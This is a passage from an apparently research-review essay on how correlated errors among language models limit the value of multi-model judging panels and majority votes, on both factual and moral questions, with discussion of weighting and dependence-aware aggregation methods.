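Guneet Kohli's study *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured how far a panel of nine models falls short of independence. The models came from seven developers and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In two tasks, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, AlphaNLI, they chose which of two hypotheses better explained a situation. One hundred people had labelled each item in these three tasks, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. In the fourth task, RewardBench, which had its own answer key, the models chose the better of two chatbot responses. Each task had 1,000 items.

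To estimate what independent voting would achieve, Kohli sorted the items of the first three tasks into three groups by how much the human labellers disagreed. For each group and each correct answer, he recorded how often each judge gave each possible answer. He then simulated 10,000 votes on every item, drawing each judge's answer separately from those frequencies.

| Task | Average r | Effective votes | Simulated independent panel | Actual panel | Best single judge |
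|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

The actual panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the simulated one on the three language tasks and 7 points short on RewardBench. It was less accurate than its best member on three of the four tasks, and its 0.2-point lead on MNLI is too small to be meaningful. Given MNLI's average accuracy of 67.5 percent and r of 0.391, the one-factor formula limits even an infinitely large panel to about 72 percent, which the nine judges had already reached. The match is rough because the formula assumes two options and MNLI has three.

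All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and they were right on 290 of these, or 90.9 percent. If their errors had been independent, their unanimous verdicts would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, for which the majority was right on only 63.1 percent of items.

Changing the prompt's wording, reordering the options or raising the sampling temperature made little difference to the correlation between the judges' errors on MNLI. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent. Althoubi found that reasoning makes a single model's errors more uniform, and both results suggest that reasoning can lead models to the same mistake.

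Panels of people looked more independent than panels of models. Kohli drew ten human labels per item and found 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, which implies average correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. But the comparison favours people, because he drew the labels from the pooled answers rather than following individual annotators, and the answer key for these tasks is the most common answer in the same pool. If most annotators share a misconception, it counts as correct and a model that avoids it is marked wrong. The comparison therefore shows that models depart from majority human opinion in similar ways, but not that people make more independent mistakes about the truth.

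All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, whereas independent voting would produce fewer than one such item. Some of these shared errors may reflect problems with the answer key, since fewer than half of the human labellers had chosen the "correct" answer on 22 of the 51. But the key probably doesn't explain all the correlation, because the judges were just as strongly correlated on RewardBench, whose key doesn't come from these labellers. These results cover four classification tasks and one set of judges, and other tasks or models could give different figures.

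### Shared difficulty and shared mistakes

Some of the correlation between different models' errors arises only because some questions are harder than others, as is also true of repeated samples from one model. Kohli tried to remove this effect in several ways.

His simulated panel already allows for some of it, since its judges are less accurate on items that divide people. With three levels of difficulty, this explained only 6.8 percent of the shortfall on MNLI. With ten levels, it explained more, but between 66 and 87 percent of the shortfall remained unexplained, depending on the task.

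Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This kept each judge's number of errors at each level the same but removed any further tendency for judges to err on the same items. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060, and none of 10,000 shuffles came close to the original figure. On the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges still had only 2.67 effective votes.

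These tests measure difficulty for people, which may differ from difficulty for models. A sentence that few people misread could be worded in a way that confuses every model. The vote is the same whether this is called a difficult question or a shared mistake.

How to improve the panel depends on whether its errors come from guessing or from a misconception. More voters or more information can help when models guess on a hard question, because their answers scatter. But a misconception produces the same wrong answer each time, so only a voter without it can help.

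### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked for shared misconceptions by checking whether two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong option. They used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, Helm and HuggingFace.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
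|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

One pair of Helm models, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, chose the same wrong answer 99.87 percent of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Someone who assembled a panel of models from different companies could have included both and gained almost nothing from the second.

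Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more when both were wrong, even after accounting for shared developers and, on HuggingFace, for shared architecture and similar size. Their Helm estimates imply that when two models from different companies are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option about 60 percent of the time if both have average accuracy. The rate rises to about 74 percent if each is one standard deviation above average.

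Part of this pattern may arise because the questions that strong models still miss are more likely to have one especially tempting wrong option. Some of these questions may also have an error in the answer key, in which case the models agree because they are right. Even so, the pattern limits how much panels gain from better models. The members make fewer errors, but those errors overlap more, so a majority vote can correct fewer of them.

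This way of measuring shared mistakes is no use for two-option moral questions, where all wrong verdicts are the same anyway.

More recently, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, a legal benchmark of 305 questions with four options each (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*). The majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, while Gemini alone was right on 90.5 percent. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

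The majority vote scored almost 10 points higher than the average model, which scored 74.6 percent, and it beat 11 of the 15 models individually, so Manrique and colleagues are too harsh when they conclude that majority voting doesn't help. But the vote was much less accurate than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. Fifteen independent voters with the same average accuracy would be right about 98 percent of the time, even if all their errors fell on the same wrong option.

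The paper also stresses that at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, and infers that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time, so the figure is not evidence of knowledge that a better voting method could recover.

### Agreement without accuracy

In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Tyler Dooskin (2026) tested AI judges against real events rather than human labels. He asked them to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows two versions of a web page to different visitors and records which does better. Dooskin reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

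Two Gemini models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.74, but with the actual results at only about 0.2. When one of the models was run with two different prompts, its two sets of answers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.88 and with the results, again, at about 0.2. In one test, all 36 votes across two panels went to an interactive sign-up process that introduced the product gradually, but the plain sign-up form won.

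Dooskin's explanation is that the judges had absorbed the web-design profession's beliefs about what ought to work. Fifteen human practitioners also agreed with one another on 50 tests (kappa = 0.53), but their predictions were no better than chance, and their majority was right on 24 of the 50. Shared training can evidently lead people, as well as models, to agree on wrong answers.

Dooskin estimates that a panel's 16 votes were worth about two independent votes, and that the 15 experts' votes were also worth about two. These estimates use the correlation between votes rather than between errors, so they aren't directly comparable with Kohli's. Sixteen judges who were always right would always agree, and the same calculation would count their votes as one independent vote, so the high agreement is a warning sign here only because the predictions were so poor.

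The study is also narrow, since two Gemini models are hardly a diverse panel. Dooskin calls the comparison exploratory, and his company sells a product based on these judges. The study is useful for the moral case because the judges' predictions were less accurate than their agreement suggested. If nobody had known which web pages won, a kappa of 0.88 would have looked like strong support for the predictions.

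### Why models make the same mistakes

None of these studies retrained models to test what causes shared errors, so they infer causes from patterns in their results. The clearest explanation is that models share components. On HuggingFace, models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer about 8 percentage points more often than others, and models from the same company did so about 7 points more often. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues found latent correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families.

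But choosing models from different companies removes only part of the correlation between their errors. In Kohli's study, the average error correlation on MNLI was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all of models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro highest at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven developers had only 1.93 effective votes, while an average panel of seven had 2.09.

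Overlapping training text is a plausible cause of these correlations between different companies' models, and it would explain Dooskin's results too. Models may also make the same errors because they lack the same information. Some of the hardest Colombian questions depended on a document that the prompt didn't include, or on court rulings too recent for the training data. On others, the correct answer was "both" or "none of the above", but the models tended to choose a specific option that looked plausible. In Kohli's study, the judges overused "contradiction", which accounted for about half of the MNLI items that all nine got wrong.

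Familiarity may also bias models that judge one another's writing. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four model families judged each other's responses. Each family received 3 to 8 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the other three. Judges found text from their own family more predictable, and adjusting for predictability reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent. This bias is a good reason to mix families, because judges from different families favour different responses, so their biases partly cancel.

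### When a panel beats its members

A panel can look successful or unsuccessful depending on whether one compares it with its average member or its best:

| Task | Average member | Panel | Best member | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, nine models | 67.5% | 72.0% | 71.8% | *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* |
| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% | 84.3% | 90.5% | Manrique and colleagues |

Kohli points out that this difference explains why *Replacing Judges with Juries* could report that panels work well. The paper compared panels with the average judge, which a panel can beat just by diluting the errors of its weaker members.

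Some majority votes are more accurate than every one of their members. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify speakers in audio recordings of city council meetings as officials or members of the public. They ran the model in three set-ups, which differed in the examples and surrounding speech it was given. The set-ups correctly classified 84.7, 85.2 and 86.7 percent of 1,761 speakers, and their majority vote correctly classified 87.7 percent. The majority's lead over the best set-up could be due to chance (p = 0.097), but its lead over each of the other two was clear.

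The three set-ups used the same model, so the gain must have come from giving it different evidence. The gain was still small compared with that from three independent voters with the same accuracies, who would be right about 94.3 percent of the time.

Choosing models that are accurate but not too similar can also reduce errors. On the medical questions, Turkmen and colleagues used labelled examples to pick five such models. Their combined answers were wrong 16.3 percent of the time, compared with 17.0 percent for the five most accurate models and about 17 percent for the best model alone. The method for combining each group's answers was also fitted to labelled examples, so the gain isn't available where no answer key exists.

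Averaging is more dependable when models give numbers than when they choose between options. The squared error of the average estimate equals the mean squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance, so it can't exceed that mean, even when the models' errors are strongly correlated. But averaging helps much more when some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose the true value is 100. If two models estimate 80 and 110, their squared errors are 400 and 100, with a mean of 250, while their average, 95, has a squared error of only 25. If they estimate 80 and 90, the mean is again 250, but their average, 85, has a squared error of 225.

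The average of several models' forecasts can be more accurate than any single model's and still be less accurate than always answering 50 percent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven 2026) asked 15 models for the probability that various events would happen. It scored them by the average squared distance between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower scores are better. On 208 questions, the plain average of the forecasts scored 0.266 and the best single model scored 0.273, while always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.250.

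Some models' training data probably also included the outcomes of some questions. On 94 questions settled after all the models' training data ended, the plain average scored 0.313 and was on the right side of 50 percent only 51 percent of the time. A weighted combination whose weights were learned from earlier outcomes scored 0.241, better than any single model. The weights tended to be larger for models whose errors were more independent of the others', but were almost unrelated to each model's accuracy. A mediocre model with unusual errors can thus be more useful to a panel than a good one that makes the same errors as the others, provided there are known outcomes from which to learn the weights.

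Whether a vote should be compared with its best member or its average member depends on whether anyone can identify the best one in advance. A law firm with a good benchmark can use the model that scores highest. Nobody has an answer key for the nurse's lie, so the realistic alternative to a vote may be one model chosen more or less at random. Beating the average member would then be a real improvement. But a majority vote, unlike an average of estimates, doesn't guarantee even that, because it does worse than a randomly chosen member whenever most but not all of the members are wrong.

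## Do panels of different models give better moral verdicts?

Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers have to test panels by comparing them with people, and few have done so. The most direct test is in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, which compared a "model council" of ten models with each of those models alone on its 1,618 forum dilemmas.

For each dilemma, the researchers calculated the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable. They then collected as many verdicts from a model as they had from people, about 32 on average, and measured the gap

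Δ = | share of people who say "acceptable" − share of model verdicts that are "acceptable" |.

If 60 percent of people answer "acceptable" and a model answers "acceptable" 90 percent of the time, the gap is 0.30, and a smaller gap is better. The researchers pooled the ten models' verdicts into a single share of "acceptable" verdicts for the council, so its result was a spread of opinion rather than a majority vote.

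| Average gap | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Best single model (OpenAI's o1) | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Mean of the ten models' own gaps | 0.29 | 0.35 |

The council barely beat o1 in one setting and tied with it in the other. It did much better than the average member, but pooling shares is a form of averaging, so the pooled share's gap can't be larger than the average member's gap, apart from sampling noise.

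A gap of 0.22 is also only slightly better than simple strategies would achieve. The dilemmas are spread almost evenly over levels of human agreement, from an even split to unanimity. Someone who answered "acceptable" half the time on every dilemma would therefore have an average gap of about 0.25. So would someone who always gave the verdict that most people favoured, because the minority averages about 25 percent. No majority vote could do better than about 0.25 on this measure, so the council's score is not evidence for majority voting.

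The models came close to human opinion where nearly everyone agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the gap between the models and human opinion rose to about 0.30 for the council and 0.34 for the GPT models, because even the best models often gave the same verdict, usually "acceptable", nearly every time. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that models allocating scarce resources can also look aligned with people in clear cases but diverge sharply in contested ones. The council may have done better on contested dilemmas only because ten models disagree more than one model does, which makes their pooled answers look more like those of a divided public.

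### How many verdicts can a vote change?

A majority vote can improve on its members only where they disagree. The five newer models that Madur tested gave the same verdict on 79 of 100 scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed. A 4 to 1 split has six agreeing pairs and a 3 to 2 split has four, so 15 scenarios must have split 4 to 1 and six 3 to 2.

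These numbers limit how much more or less accurate a panel can be than its average member. The vote overrules one of the five models on 15 scenarios and two on six, so it changes a randomly chosen model's verdict on an average of 5.4 scenarios in 100. The panel would be 5.4 percentage points more accurate than its average member if the majority were right on every disputed scenario, and 5.4 points less accurate if it were wrong on all of them. The three leading models in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* agreed in 91.2 percent of pairwise comparisons, which by the same reasoning limits the gain or loss to 4.4 points.

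On the disputed scenarios alone, the possible gain or loss is much larger, at about 26 points. Madur describes the models' agreement on these scenarios as close to chance, but selecting scenarios on which models disagree is bound to make agreement look low. With reasoning turned on, the average number of agreeing pairs rose from 5.4 to 6.7, though the statistical evidence for this increase is modest. Madur had no correct labels, so reasoning could have led models to the right verdict or to the same mistake.

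A panel has more room to help with everyday disputes that have five possible verdicts. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's tests, Qwen2.5-72B had a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of only 0.32 to 0.44 with the other models. But on disputes where rewriting the story changed at least one model's verdict, agreement between models rose by 1.8 percentage points on average, which suggests that many of the changes brought an outlier into line with the rest. A dissenting vote may therefore depend on how the story is told rather than reflect a stable view that could correct the other models.

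### Weighting models by their agreement with the group

An equal vote gives every model the same weight, even if some judge better than others. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* tries to estimate each model's reliability and weight its judgments accordingly. Four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-2-13B, read summaries of 42,501 everyday disputes. They scored the narrator's behaviour from 0 (immoral) to 1 (acceptable) under five approaches to ethics, such as utilitarianism and deontology (judging acts by duties and rules).

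The method assumes that each case has a hidden label, "acceptable" or "immoral", and that a model's scores cluster around one average for acceptable cases and another for immoral ones. It starts by guessing that these averages are 0.8 and 0.2 for every model, then alternates between two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Calculate the probability that each case is acceptable, giving more influence to models whose scores separate the two kinds of case clearly.
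2. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each model's averages and how widely its scores vary around them.

GPT-4o-mini's averages settled at 0.66 and 0.42, and Llama-2-13B's at 0.53 and 0.40. GPT-4o-mini's scores separated the cases better, so they had more influence on the consensus.

To test the method, the researchers added a fake model that gave each case a score of 0 or 1 at random. When they averaged the scores without weights, the fake model matched the group's verdicts better than any real model did, because its extreme scores pulled the average toward them. The weighted method almost eliminated the fake model's influence.

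Measuring reliability by agreement with the majority makes a random voter easy to detect, because it agrees with no one consistently, but it also makes models that share a common error look reliable. Suppose that 20 of 100 cases involve comforting lies that are in fact permissible. Three models condemn every lie and get the other 80 cases right, while a fourth gets all 100 right. By this measure, the three models appear to be 100 percent reliable and the fourth 80 percent, when the three are actually 80 percent reliable and the fourth 100 percent. Weighting votes by this measure therefore reduces the influence of the only model that could have corrected the mistake.

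The paper describes its aim as "coherence over correctness" and doesn't claim to solve this problem. It says that, without ground truth, "determining what constitutes a 'better' moral consensus remains an open question".

As a preliminary check, the researchers compared the consensus with human ratings of 400 cases. The two matched on 56 percent of cases under deontology and 61 percent under utilitarianism. On the cases that people rated totally moral or totally immoral, agreement was 68 and 78 percent. The paper doesn't report how often each individual model matched the human ratings, so the check doesn't show whether combining the models helped.

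In one dispute, an uncle traded away the games console he had bought for his nephews. Asian and European raters both found this acceptable, but the models' consensus was that it was immoral. The paper suggests the models can offer a valuable alternative perspective in such cases. They may, but no result could count against the panel if both agreement and disagreement with people are counted in its favour.

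### The same verdict for different reasons

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, pairs of human annotators gave the same verdict about 88 percent of the time, and leading models matched the annotators' majority about as often. The researchers also asked people and models to choose reasons from a fixed list. When voters could choose several moral principles, such as avoiding harm or keeping promises, the researchers measured the overlap between two voters by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. When each voter chose a single reason, they measured how often two voters chose the same one.

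| Reasons compared | People with people | Leading models with one another | People with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.420 | 0.687 | 0.350 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.265 | 0.478 | 0.235 |
| Why an excuse succeeds or fails | 0.632 | 0.767 | 0.537 |
| Why an expectation is just or unjust | 0.727 | 0.760 | 0.648 |

In one item, someone tells a driver to pay at a toll booth, and the driver refuses "because I stole this car". Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while all the models called it morally wrong. These two reasons would lead to different verdicts on an excuse that is irrelevant but innocent, such as having just eaten lunch.

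If judges reach the same verdict for different reasons, that is, if anything, evidence that they are independent. Two witnesses are less likely to share a mistake if one recognized the suspect's face and the other his voice than if both relied on his face. By this standard, people and models are more independent of one another than their matching verdicts suggest. The leading models' reasons overlap more than people's do, which counts against the models' independence from one another. But good judges would also tend to cite the same reasons if those reasons were correct.

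The reasons models give may also have little to do with how they reach their verdicts. Madur asked each model to name the ethical framework behind its verdict. Turning on reasoning changed the named framework in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios, depending on the model, and for every model the framework changed more often than the verdict. Different stated reasons are therefore only weak evidence that two models would make different mistakes.

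### Leanings that models share

Models cite many of the same values as people, but they concentrate on fewer of them. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, the models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of their mentions of values, while people's ten most common values made up 35.2 percent of theirs. Nine values appeared on both lists. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's. Some of this difference is unsurprising, because the human reasons came from many commenters and the models' reasons came from ten systems.

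Different models also lean the same way when they choose advice. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas with two options each. GPT-4o had labelled each option with the main value behind it, and the researchers grouped these values into four families. When options from different families competed, all three models chose "benevolence and connection" least often and favoured "exploration and growth" over it. A panel of these models would tend to repeat that preference.

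The study by Chen and colleagues shows that the models share a preference, which is what matters for independence, but it doesn't show that this preference makes their advice worse. The study had no human choices for comparison, and people who ask strangers whether to leave a job or a relationship may often have good reason to leave.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, found an even closer match between models. They calculated how often ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, chose actions that expressed each of ten values. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 among 47 Americans.

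The contrast exaggerates how alike the models are. Each person answered only about a hundred questions, so individual human profiles are noisy, whereas most models answered 15,000 questions in five versions. The average human profile also had a correlation of 0.99 with the models'. Models with matching profiles can still give different verdicts. For example, two models that each choose the safer option on half of all questions have the same profile, even if they choose it on opposite halves.

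Models may also understate how much moral views differ between countries. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues found that the average variance between countries on 19 moral topics was 0.075 in the World Values Survey, but only 0.004 to 0.021 in scores from five language models. The models' scores came from differences between log probabilities, which aren't in the same units as survey answers, so this comparison may exaggerate the gap. But the topics that divided countries most in the survey also weren't the most divisive in the models' scores, and that comparison doesn't depend on units.

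None of these models had more than 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models, and those trained to follow instructions, often reflected moral consensus better. Greater size hasn't removed the problem, though. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) reports that most of the 19 models it tested on crash dilemmas, such as whether to spare the young or the old, agreed only weakly with individual countries' preferences. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) attributes models' leaning toward Western values partly to skewed training data and unequal participation in the internet.

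However, *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different developers differed consistently in how much weight they gave to broad concerns such as care and loyalty, though it used a small sample of questions. It also found that more advanced models departed further from its human baseline. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, larger models came closer to human preferences in crash dilemmas. Whether models approach human opinion as they improve seems to depend on the questions.

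### A shared ranking made by averaging

Averaging can also make models appear to share moral priorities that their individual choices don't follow. *Do large language models rank moral values?* asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using seven kinds of violation, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty. Each model faced 12 sets of choices that differed in severity and in the order of the options. Averaged across the 12 sets, the choices of four of the five models gave nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking didn't match the model's choices in any of the 12 sets.

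An example with two sets and three violations shows how this can happen:

| Probability of judging the first worse | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm against disloyalty | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Harm against unfairness | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Disloyalty against unfairness | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Ranking, worst first | harm, disloyalty, unfairness | unfairness, harm, disloyalty | harm, unfairness, disloyalty |

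The researchers averaged scores within each model, but averaging them across a panel could likewise create a ranking that no member holds. Averaging over different questions is riskier than averaging over two orders of the same question, because a model may have good reasons to rank loyalty higher in one situation than in another.

This weakens the evidence from the nearly identical value profiles that Huang and colleagues found, since those are averages over thousands of questions. It doesn't affect Madur's figures, because they compare verdicts on one scenario at a time.

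### Do models agree because they are right?

Different models may agree that gratuitous cruelty is wrong because it is wrong, just as calculators from different companies all give 408 for 17 × 24 because that is the correct answer. But the models' developers also train them on overlapping texts, hire annotators who follow similar instructions, and aim for similarly helpful and inoffensive assistants. These similarities could lead the models to agree on a moral verdict whether or not it was correct.

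Some near-unanimous "errors" on factual tests support the first explanation. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to more than 12,000 questions and found seven on which at least 36 models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. On six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

A case from *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) fits the second explanation better. People thought campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners was much less moral than campaigning to release wrongfully convicted ones, but the four models tested largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. The paper attributes this to models responding to similarity in wording rather than in meaning. Few moral theories would treat the prisoners' guilt as irrelevant, so this looks like a shared mistake, and a vote among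 the four models would probably repeat it.

No published study appears to report how strongly different models' errors correlate on moral questions. The closest direct evidence is in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, which found that different kinds of model made larger errors on topics such as political violence and wife-beating. But the paper measures error as distance from national survey averages, and its results show which topics are hard, not how often two models get the same question wrong.

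The figures in *Agreement Is Not Alignment* do allow a rough estimate, if the annotators' majority verdict stands in for the correct one. Each of the three leading models departed from that verdict on about 11.4 percent of items, and any two models agreed with each other on about 91.2 percent. With two options, two models that agree are either both right or both wrong, so these figures imply that both departed from the majority verdict on about 7.0 percent of items. Independent errors would coincide on only 1.3 percent. The error correlation is then

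r = (0.070 − 0.013) / (0.114 × 0.886) ≈ 0.56,

which makes the three models worth about 1.4 effective votes. The correlation is higher than the 0.33 to 0.44 that *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports for language tasks and chatbot comparisons.

But the annotators all came from a broadly Central European background. If they were wrong about an item and the models were right, the estimate counts the models' agreement as a shared error, when it is evidence that the models agree because they are right.

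Sasahara and colleagues propose testing whether votes are dependent by looking at how often a panel splits. Their method is to calculate how often independent voters of equal competence would disagree, then adjust for easy questions and unequal competence. If disagreement is still rarer than expected, the votes are probably dependent. Adjusting for easy questions is difficult without an answer key. If the models voted independently and all of Madur's scenarios were equally hard, unanimity on 79 of 100 would imply that each model was right either 95 percent or 5 percent of the time. The other 21 scenarios should then include about 19 splits of 4 to 1 and two of 3 to 2, but there were 15 and six. Independent models could produce that pattern if some scenarios were much harder than others, and so could models with shared biases.

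Growing agreement among better models doesn't settle the question either, because more accurate models also share more of their wrong answers, as Kim and colleagues found. Experiments that change one possible cause at a time would be more informative:

| Change | If models agree because they are right | If they agree because of shared training |
|---|---|---|
| Train models on separate texts with different annotators | They still reach the same verdict | Their verdicts follow their texts and annotators |
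| Change a morally important fact but little of the wording | Their verdicts change when they should | Their verdicts often stay the same |
| Change the wording but none of the facts | Their verdicts stay the same | Their verdicts often change together |

The first experiment would be the most revealing and the most expensive. Developers could, for example, train several models only on texts by people who accepted slavery. If all of those models defended slavery, their agreement would clearly come from the texts. If they condemned it, that would be strong evidence that models can reach moral conclusions their sources rejected. The comparison of American and Chinese models by Huang and colleagues is a much weaker version of this test, because companies in both countries probably train on much of the same internet text.

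## Can other voting rules, more varied voters or discussion make up for shared errors?

The rough estimate above suggests that three leading models are worth only about 1.4 independent votes on moral questions. If so, a majority vote among them can correct few mistakes. Researchers have tried to do better by weighting the voters, raising the number of votes needed, recruiting different kinds of voter, and letting models discuss a question before they answer. Several of these methods work well on factual tasks, but most of them have to be trained on correct answers, which aren't available for moral questions.

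### Giving better voters more weight

When voters err independently and the two options start out equally likely, the most accurate rule gives a voter of competence p the weight

log(p / (1 − p))

and picks the option with the larger total. The weight is the logarithm of the odds that the voter is right, so adding weights amounts to multiplying odds, as Bayes's theorem requires. A voter who is no better than a coin has a weight of zero. A voter who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the rule treats its vote as evidence for the other option.

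Models with competence 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 have weights of 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The strong model therefore decides every weighted vote, which raises the panel's accuracy from 0.792 to 0.9. Six models of competence 0.6 would have to vote against it to overrule it.

A voter's answers may also deserve different weights. The cautious model answers "wrong" for 80 percent of wrong acts and "permissible" for 55 percent of permissible ones. Its "wrong" vote multiplies the odds that an act is wrong by 0.80/0.45, or about 1.8. Its "permissible" vote multiplies the odds that the act is permissible by 0.55/0.20, or 2.75, because the model gives that answer less readily. So 16 "wrong" votes from this model barely outweigh 9 "permissible" votes.

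Setting these weights requires an answer key, or an estimate of each model's competence from how often it agrees with the group. Such an estimate gives more weight to models that share the group's mistakes. The weights also don't account for dependence between models. Suppose three models of competence 0.7 are copies that always agree, and a fourth, independent model has competence 0.8. The copies have a combined weight of 2.54 against 1.39, so they always win and the vote is right 70 percent of the time. If the copies counted as one voter, the fourth model would win and the vote would be right 80 percent of the time. Kohli found only small gains from reweighting his nine judges.

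### Rules that take dependence into account

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the assumption of independence. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with one another. Applied to moral verdicts, it makes the probability of a set of votes proportional to

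exp(Σ hⱼvⱼ + Σ Wⱼₖvⱼvₖ),

where the second sum runs over every pair of judges. Here vⱼ is 1 if judge j votes "wrong" and 0 if it votes "permissible", and hⱼ sets how readily it votes "wrong". The coupling Wⱼₖ is positive if judges j and k tend to vote "wrong" together. Both h and W can have different values for acts that really are wrong and acts that really are permissible. If the couplings are the same for both kinds of act, the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights adjusted for dependence. If they differ, the best rule also considers which judges agree with which.

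Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a rule assuming independence can keep making errors however many judges vote, even though every judge beats chance, while a rule that models the dependence makes almost none. The following invented case fits their theorem:

| Kind of act | Share of all acts | Share of models voting "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | 50% | 35% |
| Wrong, and most models notice | 40% | 90% |
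| Wrong, but most models miss it | 10% | 10% |

Each model correctly judges 65 percent of the permissible acts and 74 percent of the wrong ones. Under a rule that assumes independence, a 10 percent vote for "wrong" counts as overwhelming evidence that the act is permissible, so the rule errs on a tenth of all acts, even with a million models. Someone who knew the table would see that permissible acts never produce such a lopsided vote. They would judge an act wrong whenever the vote split 90 to 10 in either direction, and would almost never err.

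Turkmen and colleagues prove that, under their statistical model, no way of combining votes can beat a fixed limit. This is compatible with the table because the two involve different kinds of shared mistake. In the table, a shared mistake produces a pattern of votes that correct verdicts never produce. In their statistical model, the votes look the same whether a large majority is right or wrong, so no rule can separate the two cases. Moral errors may often be of the second kind. If AI models condemn harmless comforting lies exactly as they condemn cruel ones, the mistake can't be detected from their votes.

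Modelling the dependence between the models' judgments helped a lot on real tasks. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1, judged whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a summary was accurate.

| Accuracy | Equal votes | Weighted, assuming independence | Same couplings for both labels | Different couplings for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
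| Passages | 80.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% |
| Toxic comments | 69.5% | 69.4% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| Summaries | 56.1% | 73.7% | 80.6% | 80.1% |

The method learned its weights and couplings without an answer key, which makes it the most promising of these repairs for moral questions. It needs every judge's vote on many items of the same kind, and these results used between 1,000 and 3,000 items per task. Ten judges form 45 pairs, each with its own coupling to estimate. The couplings also varied by task. Judges were nearly independent on bad summaries but strongly coupled on good ones, while on comments they were about equally coupled for both labels. Couplings learned from verdicts about lying might therefore be misleading for verdicts about euthanasia.

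Working without an answer key also requires assuming that most judges beat chance, because the votes can't show which label is which. The same is true of the method in *Beyond Human Judgment*. Toxicity is the closest of the three tasks to a moral question, and its answer key was the opinion of at least half the human annotators, so the improvement there shows a better match with people's judgments.

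### Requiring more than a majority

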